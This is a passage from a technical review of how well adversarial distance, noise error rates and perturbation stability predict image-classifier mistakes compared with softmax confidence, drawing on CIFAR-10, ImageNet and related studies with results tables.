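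The three measures can also disagree in a network, because its logits are steeper around some inputs than others and its boundaries are curved. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature at boundary points of networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every point, the boundary curved towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others.

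The example also assumes that inputs near the boundary are ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, the network's ordinary test errors tended to lie close to the true boundary, on images that were also harder for people. But attacks could flip the network's decisions almost everywhere, including on images that no person would get wrong. When Kindermans and Staats restricted attacks to images that the task could contain, attacks caused 90% fewer errors, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary.

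An adversarial distance can be short because the image is ambiguous, or because a stray piece of the network's decision boundary lies near the image even though it is clear. Only ambiguity is a reason to expect an error. How well distance predicts errors depends on how often each cause applies, and finding that out requires experiments on real images.

### Distance and accuracy on test images

The main early evidence comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate the Euclidean distance from each test image to the boundary. They then divided the images into ten equal groups by distance and calculated each group's accuracy and mean confidence. They did this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a different network for each.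 The networks' accuracies were 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%, respectively.

On all three datasets, accuracy rose with distance, so the fragile decisions were wrong more often. Mean confidence also rose, but it exceeded accuracy in every group. In general, over-confidence was greatest among the least robust images and close to zero among the most robust. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its least robust images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

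The results for the ten groups don't establish that a fragile decision deserves less trust than its confidence suggests. Suppose a network is over-confident mainly when its confidence is around 70%, and most of the least robust images have a confidence of about 70%. The network would then be over-confident on that group even if distance contained no information beyond confidence. A separate test is needed to determine whether distance predicts errors among predictions with equal confidence.

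Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times. The five versions' predicted probabilities varied most for the least robust images. Fragility under small input changes and instability under retraining are different properties, but they often affect the same images.

Qin and colleagues then used distance to improve training. Ordinary training pushes the network to give the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly and spreads the remainder over all the classes, which discourages over-confidence. The researchers divided the training images into ten groups by distance and adjusted the target separately for each group. On CIFAR-10, this gave an expected calibration error of 0.6%, compared with 1.2% when they adjusted a single target for all images. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the errors were 6.4% and 9.6%. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 2.3%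 and 2.7%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

These results suggest that distance helps identify where a network is over-confident, but they don't show that it is more informative than confidence on new images. Qin and colleagues could not group the training images by confidence, because a network that has fitted its training data assigns near 100% confidence to almost all of them.

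*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) later replicated the basic finding with other networks. Misclassified images tended to be closer to the boundary for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer, a newer design, on ImageNet. The paper measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel instead of the Euclidean length. Its method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken the predicted class more. It then changes all the pixels by the same amount in those directions and searches for the smallest amount that flips the class.

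Yan and Weng also report how well distance separates correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC was 0.93 for a wide convolutional network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.83 for a ResNet-18, and 0.85 for an ImageNet network trained with their own method. All these networks follow designs published in 2020 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for larger, more recent models.

An exact distance hardly seems to matter for this purpose. Yan and Weng compared five ways of estimating it on the same type of network, and the AUROCs were all between 0.957 and 0.965, even though the methods' speeds ranged from 6 to 825 images a second. A rough search overestimates the distances, but apparently by similar enough proportions to leave most of the ranking unchanged.

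### Distances are not comparable between networks

Even if fragile decisions are wrong more often within a network, a network with larger distances doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes, because training can change the distances without making the network more accurate. Yan and Weng compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with two alternatives. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has made harder to classify, which pushes the boundary away from them. Reversed adversarial training uses images that a similar procedure has made easier to classify. The table gives the median distances in ten-thousandths of a unit and the AUROC from ranking the predictions by distance.

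| Training | Median for correct decisions | Median for wrong decisions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

In each network, the median distance to the decision boundary was five to seven times larger for correct decisions than for wrong ones. But the wrong decisions of the adversarially trained network were about twice as far from the boundary as the correct decisions of the network with reversed training. A distance cut-off that finds errors in one network would therefore be useless in the other.

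The distances are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the median distance for correct decisions under ordinary training is less than a quarter of one brightness step in a standard image file. Nearly every decision is fragile by this measure, including most of the correct ones. A small adversarial distance is therefore informative only when compared with the distances for other images in the same network.

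Yan and Weng explain the unchanged AUROC by saying that adversarial training moves the boundary away from both correctly classified and misclassified images. This explanation is incomplete, because in their wide network adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, and reversed training raised it to 0.950.

Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. For 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs, they looked for the nearest boundary in up to 50 directions at right angles to one another. The distance increased only slowly from one direction to the next, so even a correct decision usually has a boundary close by in dozens of directions.

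Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 networks that resist attacks with ordinary networks of the same design. The robust networks were less confident in their wrong predictions, even on unaltered images, but they were not always better calibrated. Some of them had more training data than their counterparts, so the difference may not be due to robustness alone. The robust networks were also less confident in general, so their lower confidence in mistakes doesn't by itself make the mistakes easier to find.

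For networks that predict a number, the matching question is whether sensitivity to noise is related to average error size. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a robustness measure that suggests a probable upper limit on a network's mean squared error over a dataset, for a given amount of input noise. The measure needs only the network's inputs and outputs. This limit could help assess a network as a whole, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

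### Error rates under noise

Random noise can also show how close a network's mistakes are to a given image. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start with an image of known class and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. They assume that the noise never changes the true class. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies, and let d be the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point.

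Suppose that the original image is correctly classified and that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. As in the two-class example, the noise then crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

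Ford and colleagues checked the half-space formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified and used an attack to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The largest departure came from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits did not fit the formula either, because it became more robust to small attacks without making fewer mistakes in noise.

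A further limit is that the error rate for one wrong class predicts only the distance to that class, and the nearest error may belong to another. In one of their ImageNet examples, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found an image labelled "indri", a type of lemur, at 0.024.

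The formula fails for some boundary shapes. If a network classified every point within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly and every point beyond that wrongly, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1, but the nearest error to the photograph would be 5.7 away, not the 0.23 that the formula gives. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees a weaker result, which holds whatever shape the errors form. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The clean photograph may be much farther from one.

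The rate μ describes the surroundings of one image, while ordinary test error is the share of untouched test images that a network gets wrong. μ can therefore be above zero even if the network classifies every test image correctly. Noisy images are also harder to classify. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it correctly classified 77.5% of test images with the same noise. An ordinary network correctly classified 95% of clean test images.

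Reducing μ may do little to lower the test error or to make the network more robust to other kinds of change. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more robust to noise, but its accuracy on the most severe contrast changes was about 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

For a correct decision, d equals the adversarial distance, because the first flip produces the first error. If the decision is wrong, the image is already an error, so d is zero however stable the decision is. The half-space result therefore connects two measures of how fragile a correct decision is. It doesn't show that fragile decisions are wrong more often, and we can't tell whether it applies to a new image without knowing the image's true class.

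Accuracy in noise is a useful check on the measured distance to the nearest flip. Some defences against attacks only make the search for a flip fail, without moving the flips further away. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences and found no improvement in accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a network's measured distances grow but its errors in noise stay as common as before, the attack may have missed closer flips.

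### Estimating how often a classifier will fail in use

A user also wants to know how often a classifier will fail on the inputs it will actually meet. Software engineers describe those inputs with an operational profile, the expected frequency of each kind of input in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine this profile with local robustness in four steps:

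1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that each should contain only one true class.
2. Estimate from data how often an input will fall into each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the classifier fails to give the cell's true class.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its frequency and add the results.

The overall failure rate is λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the frequency of cell i and λᵢ is its failure rate. Suppose three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the inputs and have failure rates of 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The overall rate is 0.07% + 0.5% + 1.5%, or about 2.1%. If another user's inputs are split 55%, 25% and 20% across the same cells, the classifier will fail on about 6.6% of them.

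Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method and apply it to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They argue that a network's average adversarial distance can be misleading, because users accept some risk and need to know how likely a failure is. In the two-class example, two inputs that are both at a distance of 1 have an average flip probability of 2.3% under noise of 0.5. Two inputs at distances of 0.1 and 1.9 have the same average distance, but their average flip probability is 21%.

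The profile also matters when engineers look for faults to repair. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, point out that engineers searching for flips may waste most of their effort on inputs that users will rarely encounter. They propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use.

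Step 3 compares the classifier's decisions with the true class, because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" would never flip, even when it was wrong. For this comparison, Zhao and colleagues must assume that each small cell has a single true class. They base this assumption on earlier measurements of image datasets, in which pictures with different labels were far apart. The safe radius around each picture was usually three to seven times larger than the perturbations used in robustness studies.

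The assumption fails in the two-class example, where both classes occur at every value of the feature. Labelling each small interval with its more common class would give an estimated failure rate close to zero instead of 16%. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by counting a cell as a complete failure if its data have different labels, but this check misses mixed cells that contain only one labelled example. The method is therefore better suited to data in which the input determines the class, such as clear photographs, than to medical or financial records in which people with identical entries have different outcomes.

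Many cells contain no data at all. For these, Zhao and colleagues take a vote among the classifier's own predictions and treat the winner as the true class. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as entirely correct. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the classifier performs very badly. The results suggest that it could be a serious problem:

| Data | Test error | Average failure rate of the cells | Estimated failure rate in use |
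|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Two features, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Two features, dense data | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the sparse data, the estimated failure rate is about a tenth of the test error, and its 97.5% upper confidence limit is only 0.83%. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the test error is a direct estimate of the failure rate in use, and the much lower figure is hard to believe. They attribute the low cell failure rates to the robustness of classifiers with only two features. The votes in empty cells may explain much of the discrepancy, since the estimate and the test error agree much more closely for the dense data, which rely less on voting. The confidence limit accounts for sampling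 error but not for cells that may have the wrong label.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features, so images need a different procedure. Zhao and colleagues compressed each CIFAR-10 picture to 16 numbers, divided the resulting 16-dimensional space into cells and tested the 23,000 most frequent ones. They sampled pictures from each cell and measured how often small random changes to the pixels led to a wrong class. Each cell took almost 7 seconds, so testing them one after another would take about 43 hours.

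For CIFAR-10, the estimate (23.4%) is nearly three times the test error (8.5%) because it includes mistakes on randomly altered versions of the pictures. It would predict the failure rate in use better than the test error if users' pictures varied in the same way. But real pictures vary in things like lighting and camera angle, which uniform noise in a small region doesn't imitate, so the estimate may be no closer to that rate than the test error is.

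## Does stability add anything to confidence on ordinary data?

On ordinary test images, a plain stability score usually finds errors less well than confidence does, and at best about equally well. "Ordinary" here means images of the same kind as the training data, with no added noise and no attacker. Altered copies of an image can still help if one averages the probabilities they produce or trains a second program to read them.

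### Training a detector on altered copies

The strongest results in favour of stability come from a detector, a small second network that predicts whether the classifier's decision is wrong. In 2018, Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained one on the logits for the original image and five altered copies. These were the mirrored, grey, blurred, contrast-enhanced and gamma-altered versions described earlier, with a horizontal blur of 3 pixels, 1.3 times the contrast and a gamma of 0.85, which makes the image slightly brighter. They prepared the detector's input in three steps:

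1. Sort the original image's logits from highest to lowest.
2. Put each copy's logits in the same class order, so that the first entry always belongs to the class predicted for the original.
3. Keep only the first 5 classes for STL-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 or 20 for ImageNet, and join the lists together.

For the photograph whose logits changed from 3, 1 and 0 to 1.8, 2.1 and 0.2 after a blur, the detector's input would contain both lists. The flip appears in the second list, where the second entry is larger than the first. The sorting hides the class names, so the detector has to rely on the pattern of the numbers and can't just learn that "cat" predictions are often wrong. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained it on labelled images that the classifier had not seen, because a classifier makes too few mistakes on its own training images.

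They also trained a detector that saw only the original image's logits. Comparing the two detectors shows how much the altered copies add beyond the benefit of training a detector at all. The table gives the AUROCs for finding errors. For STL-10 and CIFAR-100, Bahat and Shakhnarovich used networks that other researchers had trained with three objectives. The confidence figure for ImageNet comes from a later extension, *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019).

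| Dataset and training objective | Confidence | Detector, original only | Detector, with copies | Gain from the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ordinary | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 | 0.032 |
| STL-10, distance-based | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.047 |
| STL-10, adversarial | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.051 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, distance-based | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.024 |
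| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 0.009 |

The copies improved the detector in all seven cases, by 0.029 on average. Training a detector on the original logits alone improved on confidence by only 0.011 on average. ImageNet was the exception, where training alone accounted for 0.024 of the total gain of 0.033 and the copies added 0.009. The ImageNet result is probably the best guide to a classifier that someone would actually use, because that network was right 81% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% for the others.

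Bahat and Shakhnarovich report their largest gain, from 0.806 to 0.884, on a different task, in which a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's top five. The maximum softmax probability is a weak baseline for that task because it includes only the probability of the first of those five classes.

A detector can use the logits in any way that helps, so its output isn't purely a measure of stability. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered probabilities on its own as a score. On STL-10, confidence reached an AUROC of 0.807. The divergence reached 0.809 with the mirror image, 0.798 with higher contrast, 0.797 with the blur, 0.787 with the gamma change and 0.708 with the grey copy.

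In 2019, Bahat and colleagues repeated the test with more networks. The divergence did better than confidence by 0.010 on ImageNet and by 0.008 and 0.001 on the ordinary STL-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. It did worse by 0.012 and 0.017 on the adversarially trained networks. So even in the work most favourable to stability, a raw measure of how much the output moves was about as good as confidence.

### A broader comparison with confidence

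The main evidence against stability scores is a preprint in which Kalita and Singh compared them with confidence across many more networks. They applied six mild perturbations to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at a quality of 75. They then calculated label stability, S, and the "confidence deviation", D, which is the average absolute change in the highest probability. Their consistency score gives the two equal weight:

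C = ½ × S + ½ × (1 − D)

The blur changed the photograph's top prediction from cat at 0.844 to dog at 0.529, a deviation of 0.315. The deviation ignores which class is on top, so a flip from cat at 0.84 to dog at 0.84 would count as no change. Kalita and Singh tried three other versions of the deviation, including one that measures how far all the probabilities move, but the best raised the consistency score's average AUROC by only 0.014. Changing the weights of S and D made almost no difference.

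The images came from CIFAR-10, STL-10, a collection of landscape and street scenes called Intel-Scene, and OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans. Kalita and Singh used five groups of models:

- Four convolutional networks on each of the four datasets. These networks were "frozen", meaning that their weights came from earlier training on ImageNet and only a new final layer was trained on the dataset itself.
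- Three frozen vision transformers on each dataset.
- Fourteen networks that other people had trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10.
- Thirteen frozen models of various designs on CIFAR-10.
- Ensembles of five final layers on top of the same frozen convolutional network, for three of the datasets.

Three random seeds for each combination give 201 evaluations, each on 1,000 test images. These evaluations are not all independent, because seven of the thirteen mixed models also belong to the first two groups and the ensembles share the first group's features.

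The competing scores included the maximum softmax probability with and without temperature scaling, the logit margin, the highest logit and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Each needs only one run of the classifier. The table gives the average AUROC for the main scores.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
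|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Final-layer ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | not given | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score was worse than confidence in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and confidence did better in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The difference was smallest, at 0.016, for the networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10, but the consistency score still beat confidence in only 3 of 42 evaluations there. With the transformers, it beat confidence in 6 of 36 evaluations, all on STL-10.

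Label stability did much worse than the consistency score, partly because of ties. On STL-10, for instance, the frozen convolutional networks predicted the same class in 97% to 98% of all tests, so most images must have received the highest possible score, and label stability can't rank those images against each other.

The confidence deviation breaks the ties, but it does so largely by measuring confidence again. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a perturbation lowers the logit margin by 1. If the margin was 6, the top probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9933, a deviation of 0.0042. If the margin was 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.50, a deviation of 0.23. The deviation is more than fifty times as large for the less confident prediction, even though the logit margin changed by the same amount.

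Stability would be most useful if it exposed confident mistakes, like prediction C in the invented example of six predictions. Kalita and Singh tested this on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. Each run had about 600 of these, and about 15 were wrong. Label stability separated the wrong predictions from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.508, which is practically chance. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. So the confident mistakes were generally not fragile under these perturbations, and the logit margin, which uses only the original logits, was the best of the three measures at detecting them.

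Kalita and Singh also fitted a statistical model that predicted errors from confidence and the margin. Adding label stability changed its AUROC by +0.001, and adding the confidence deviation as well changed it by −0.001. Neither score was useful in combination with confidence and the margin, although a score that is weak by itself can be useful in combination with others.

### Why flips mostly follow the logit margin

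The inequality behind the lower bounds on distance helps to explain these results: a flip requires a logit margin of at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement. To prove it, let z be the original logits, t the predicted class, γ the margin and Δ the displacement. Suppose that a perturbation makes class j catch up with class t or overtake it. The proof has four steps:

1. No class is closer to t than the runner-up, so zₜ − zⱼ ≥ γ.
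2. The perturbation changes the gap between t and j by Δₜ − Δⱼ. Class j catches up only if the new gap is zero or negative, so (zₜ − zⱼ) + Δₜ − Δⱼ ≤ 0. Together with the first step, this gives γ ≤ Δⱼ − Δₜ.
3. For any numbers a and b, (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), so a − b can't exceed √2 × √(a² + b²). Therefore Δⱼ − Δₜ ≤ √2 × √(Δⱼ² + Δₜ²).
4. The length of the displacement, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes for all the classes. It is at least as large as √(Δⱼ² + Δₜ²), which covers only two of them.

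It follows that

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

For example, an image with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.1 has a margin of 1.5. A perturbation that displaces the logits by −0.8, +0.8 and 0 changes them to 3.2, 3.3 and 0.1, so the second class wins. The displacement has a length of √(0.64 + 0.64), or 1.13, and √2 times this is 1.6, which is more than the margin. If the displacement were −0.7, +0.7 and 0, √2 times its length would be 1.4, which is less than the margin, so a flip would be impossible. The logits would then be 3.3, 3.2 and 0.1, and the first class would still have the highest logit.

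A large displacement doesn't guarantee a flip, because its direction matters as well as its length. If the changes were +0.8, −0.8 and 0, the displacement would be just as long, but the first class would win by 3.1 instead of 1.5.

The inequality holds for any classifier that chooses the class with the highest logit. It shows that a flip requires either a small margin or a large displacement. The original run already provides the margin, so only the displacement can add information. In the experiments, most of the images that flipped had small margins, so ranking confidence by margin already places them low.

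One can predict a new image's stability fairly safely without perturbing it. Kalita and Singh take 1,000 unlabelled images, perturb each in six ways and record √2 times its largest displacement. They use the 951st smallest of these values as a threshold. A new image whose margin exceeds the threshold receives a "no-flip certificate". If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000, the chance that it receives a certificate and that one of the six perturbations flips the classifier's decision is at most 5%.

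Across the 84 evaluations of the frozen convolutional networks and transformers, 23% of images received certificates, and only 0.02% received one and then had their classification flip. The classifiers correctly labeled 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others. Images with large margins were thus both more stable and more often correct. This difference in accuracy does not show that stability is informative beyond confidence, because the certificate depends only on the margin.

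### When could stability add information?

Stability can add information beyond the logits only if right and wrong decisions with the same logits tend to flip at different rates when the image changes slightly. Suppose that 100 photographs all have logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.1, and that the classifier is right about 80 of them. If a blur flips 10% of the right decisions and 10% of the wrong ones, it flips 8 right decisions and 2 wrong ones. Of the flipped decisions, 20% are wrong, the same share as in the whole group, so a flip is no reason for extra doubt. If the blur instead flips 10% of the right decisions and 40% of the wrong ones, it flips 8 right decisions and 8 wrong ones. Half of the flipped decisions are then wrong, compared with 12 of the other 84, or 14%.

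Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. If the displacements are independent of correctness among images with the same logits, then

P(correct | z, S, D) = P(correct | z)

and no score that combines the logits with label stability and confidence deviation can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score based on the logits alone.

The redundancy condition refers to the best possible use of the logits, and the maximum softmax probability may fall short of that. On ImageNet, the 2018 detector beat confidence by 0.024 without using any altered copies. A stability score could therefore beat confidence even when the condition holds, by making up for a poor use of the logits. In that case, a better score from the original run would achieve the same gain with less computation.

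To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of the 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. Within each group that contained enough mistakes, they checked whether wrong decisions had larger displacements than right ones. The AUROC for displacement averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. The AUROC for label stability within the groups was 0.535. Adding both measures to a model that predicted errors from the margin improved its AUROC by 0.003.

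This is good evidence that the size of the displacement helps very little in predicting errors once we know the margin. It is weaker evidence for the full redundancy condition, for two reasons. First, images with the same margin can have different logits for the remaining classes. Second, the size of a displacement leaves out its direction, and a decision may deserve more doubt when its logits move towards one rival class than when they all rise together. Label stability does reflect direction, but only when the movement is large enough to cause a flip.

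### Averaging the probabilities of the copies

The same altered copies can be more useful if one averages their probabilities instead of measuring how much they disagree. This technique, test-time augmentation, is better known as a way of making classifiers more accurate. As a score, it gives the average probability of the originally predicted class t over the original image and its K copies:

A(x) = (1/(K + 1)) × (pₜ(x) + pₜ(T₁(x)) + … + pₜ(T_K(x)))

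In a third paper, *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), Bahat and Shakhnarovich replaced their trained detector with this average. They used about 12 to 40 copies per image, mostly small shifts and mirror images. They chose a separate set for each dataset using a few labelled images that they kept out of the final test. They called their main measure "AORC", but its values in their appendix are the same as the AUROCs.

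| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Confidence | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| STL-10 | 89.1% | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet | 79.3% | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.6% | 0.690 | 0.839 |

Apart from SVHN, where confidence was unusually poor, the gains are small but consistent, between 0.011 and 0.013. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found a similar gain of about 0.009 on STL-10 when they started from an ensemble of five networks.

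On the fourteen networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence and 0.904 for the consistency score. This contradicts Kalita and Singh's prediction that no score of this general type would beat confidence on clean data. On the thirteen mixed models, averaging only equalled confidence, at 0.865. Averaging and counting can be compared fairly on these models because both used mirrored and shifted copies. The share of those copies that kept the predicted class had an AUROC of only 0.742.

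Three hypothetical predictions show why counting flips does so much worse. P and Q both have a confidence of 0.95, and R has a confidence of 0.60. Over six copies, the predicted class has an average probability of 0.94 for P, 0.71 for Q and 0.61 for R, and none of the copies flips the decision. Label stability therefore gives all three the highest score. Confidence separates R from the others but not P from Q. Averaging over the original and its six copies gives 0.94, 0.74 and 0.61, which separates all three.

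The average adjusts the original confidence by the mean change under perturbation, so it rises or falls with the probability that the copies give the predicted class. The confidence deviation treats a rise and a fall alike, and label stability counts only flips. Kalita and Singh describe each copy as another noisy estimate of the same probability. Averaging these estimates reduces the noise, while counting how often they disagree mostly measures the noise.

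They consider this result consistent with the redundancy condition. If the condition held for mirrored and shifted copies, however, no score that used those copies could beat the best possible score from the original logits. On those networks, the average beat every score they tested from the original run. So either all of those scores use the logits poorly, or the copies contain information that the logits lack. Adding copies also improved the trained detector, which suggests the second explanation, since that detector was free to use the original logits in whatever way worked best.

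Averaging over the copies helps rank the original decisions, but using the average to make new decisions may lower accuracy. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich let the average choose the class, accuracy rose slightly on most datasets but fell from 89.6% to 76.6% on SVHN. The same copies had improved the ranking of the original decisions more on SVHN than on any other dataset.

Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found larger losses with small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel medical images. Averaging predictions over 50 randomly altered copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell most for a ResNet-18 on images of bowel tissue, from 87.0% to 55.4%. The networks were trained only on unaltered images, and a rotation of up to 15 degrees changes a large share of the pixels in an image this small.

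Medeiros measured accuracy and calibration but did not test whether the averages ranked errors well. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and all its experiments took about an hour on one graphics processor. Its advice to check the copies on labelled images before relying on them is still sensible, since Bahat and Shakhnarovich also found that the best copies differed between datasets. Mirroring, for example, worked well for photographs of objects but badly for digits.

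### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Raw stability scores did not beat confidence in either set of results. Bahat and colleagues found that divergence was about as good as confidence and that consistency was somewhat worse. Kalita and Singh's divergence score also did not beat confidence on the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The large gains in the earlier work came from the trained detector, which received every logit of every copy.

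Training alone doesn't explain those gains. Kalita and Singh also trained models to combine stability with confidence, and gained almost nothing. But their models received only summaries, such as the number of flips and the average change in confidence, which omit most of the information from the copies. They did not report a detector trained on the full logits. The earlier detector may have learned something close to an average, which would fit the success of averaging in both sets of experiments.

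Stronger perturbations don't explain the difference either. Bahat and Shakhnarovich raised the contrast by 30%, and Kalita and Singh by only 10%. But when Kalita and Singh strengthened all six perturbations on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five levels to 0.755 at the strongest. In Bahat and Shakhnarovich's 2020 experiments, the confidence on a shifted copy also predicted errors less well as the shift grew. Strong changes probably flip many correct decisions too.

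The kind of perturbation seems to matter more than its strength. Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' decisions on CIFAR-10, while extra brightness flipped only 2.8%, although it changed the pixel values about twice as much. On the retinal scans, the rotation left every image unchanged, so only five of the six perturbations could have any effect. The six did not include mirroring, which was the best single transformation for the 2018 detector on STL-10. One mirrored copy raised that detector's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.834, almost two thirds of the gain from all five copies.

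The evidence is mixed on whether a mirrored copy remains useful for a classifier trained on mirrored images. In 2019, Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well they could reject errors. In 2020, Bahat and Shakhnarovich found a difference on STL-10. Averaging the original with its mirror image improved the AUROC by 0.014 for a network trained without mirrored images, but by only 0.003 for one trained with them. With the full set of copies, the gains were closer, at 0.018 and 0.013.

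Kalita and Singh did not test adversarial distance as an error score, so their results don't rule out that it adds something to confidence. The six fixed perturbations move an image in more or less arbitrary directions, whereas an attack searches for the direction in which the decision is weakest. Qin and colleagues found that accuracy rises with adversarial distance, but did not establish whether this holds among predictions with equal confidence. The distance depends on the margin, so part of any success it has in predicting errors will come from information that confidence already contains.

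Both bodies of work come from small teams, and the study by Kalita and Singh has not yet been peer reviewed. Its images are small, from 28 to 150 pixels across, and for most of their models Kalita and Singh trained only the final layer for the task. Earlier benchmarks in which softmax confidence performed competitively don't settle whether stability adds anything to it. The nine scores in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, for instance, include several that vary the network but none that perturbs the image. On ImageNet, the largest of these datasets, the only evidence comes from Bahat and Shakhnarovich. Using the altered copies improved the AUROC by 0.009 in a trained detector and by 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the network, as a simple average.

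## When do corrupted or attacked inputs make stability the better signal?

Stability can detect errors better than confidence when noise or an attack has made the classifier confident in a wrong class and mild smoothing partly undoes the damage. Experiments support this for random noise and standard attacks, but not for most other kinds of image corruption. Even for noise, the advantage is hard to use, because adding stability to a confidence-based detector improves it by almost nothing unless the detector has been trained on labelled examples of similar noise.

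### Why smoothing exposes a misled decision

Suppose a network has only two classes, bird and frog, and gives two noisy photographs the same logit margin of 3 for frog, so its confidence is 0.953 in both cases. The first photograph shows a frog. Its content contributes 4 to the margin, and the noise subtracts 1. The second photograph shows a bird. Its content contributes −4, but the noise adds 7.

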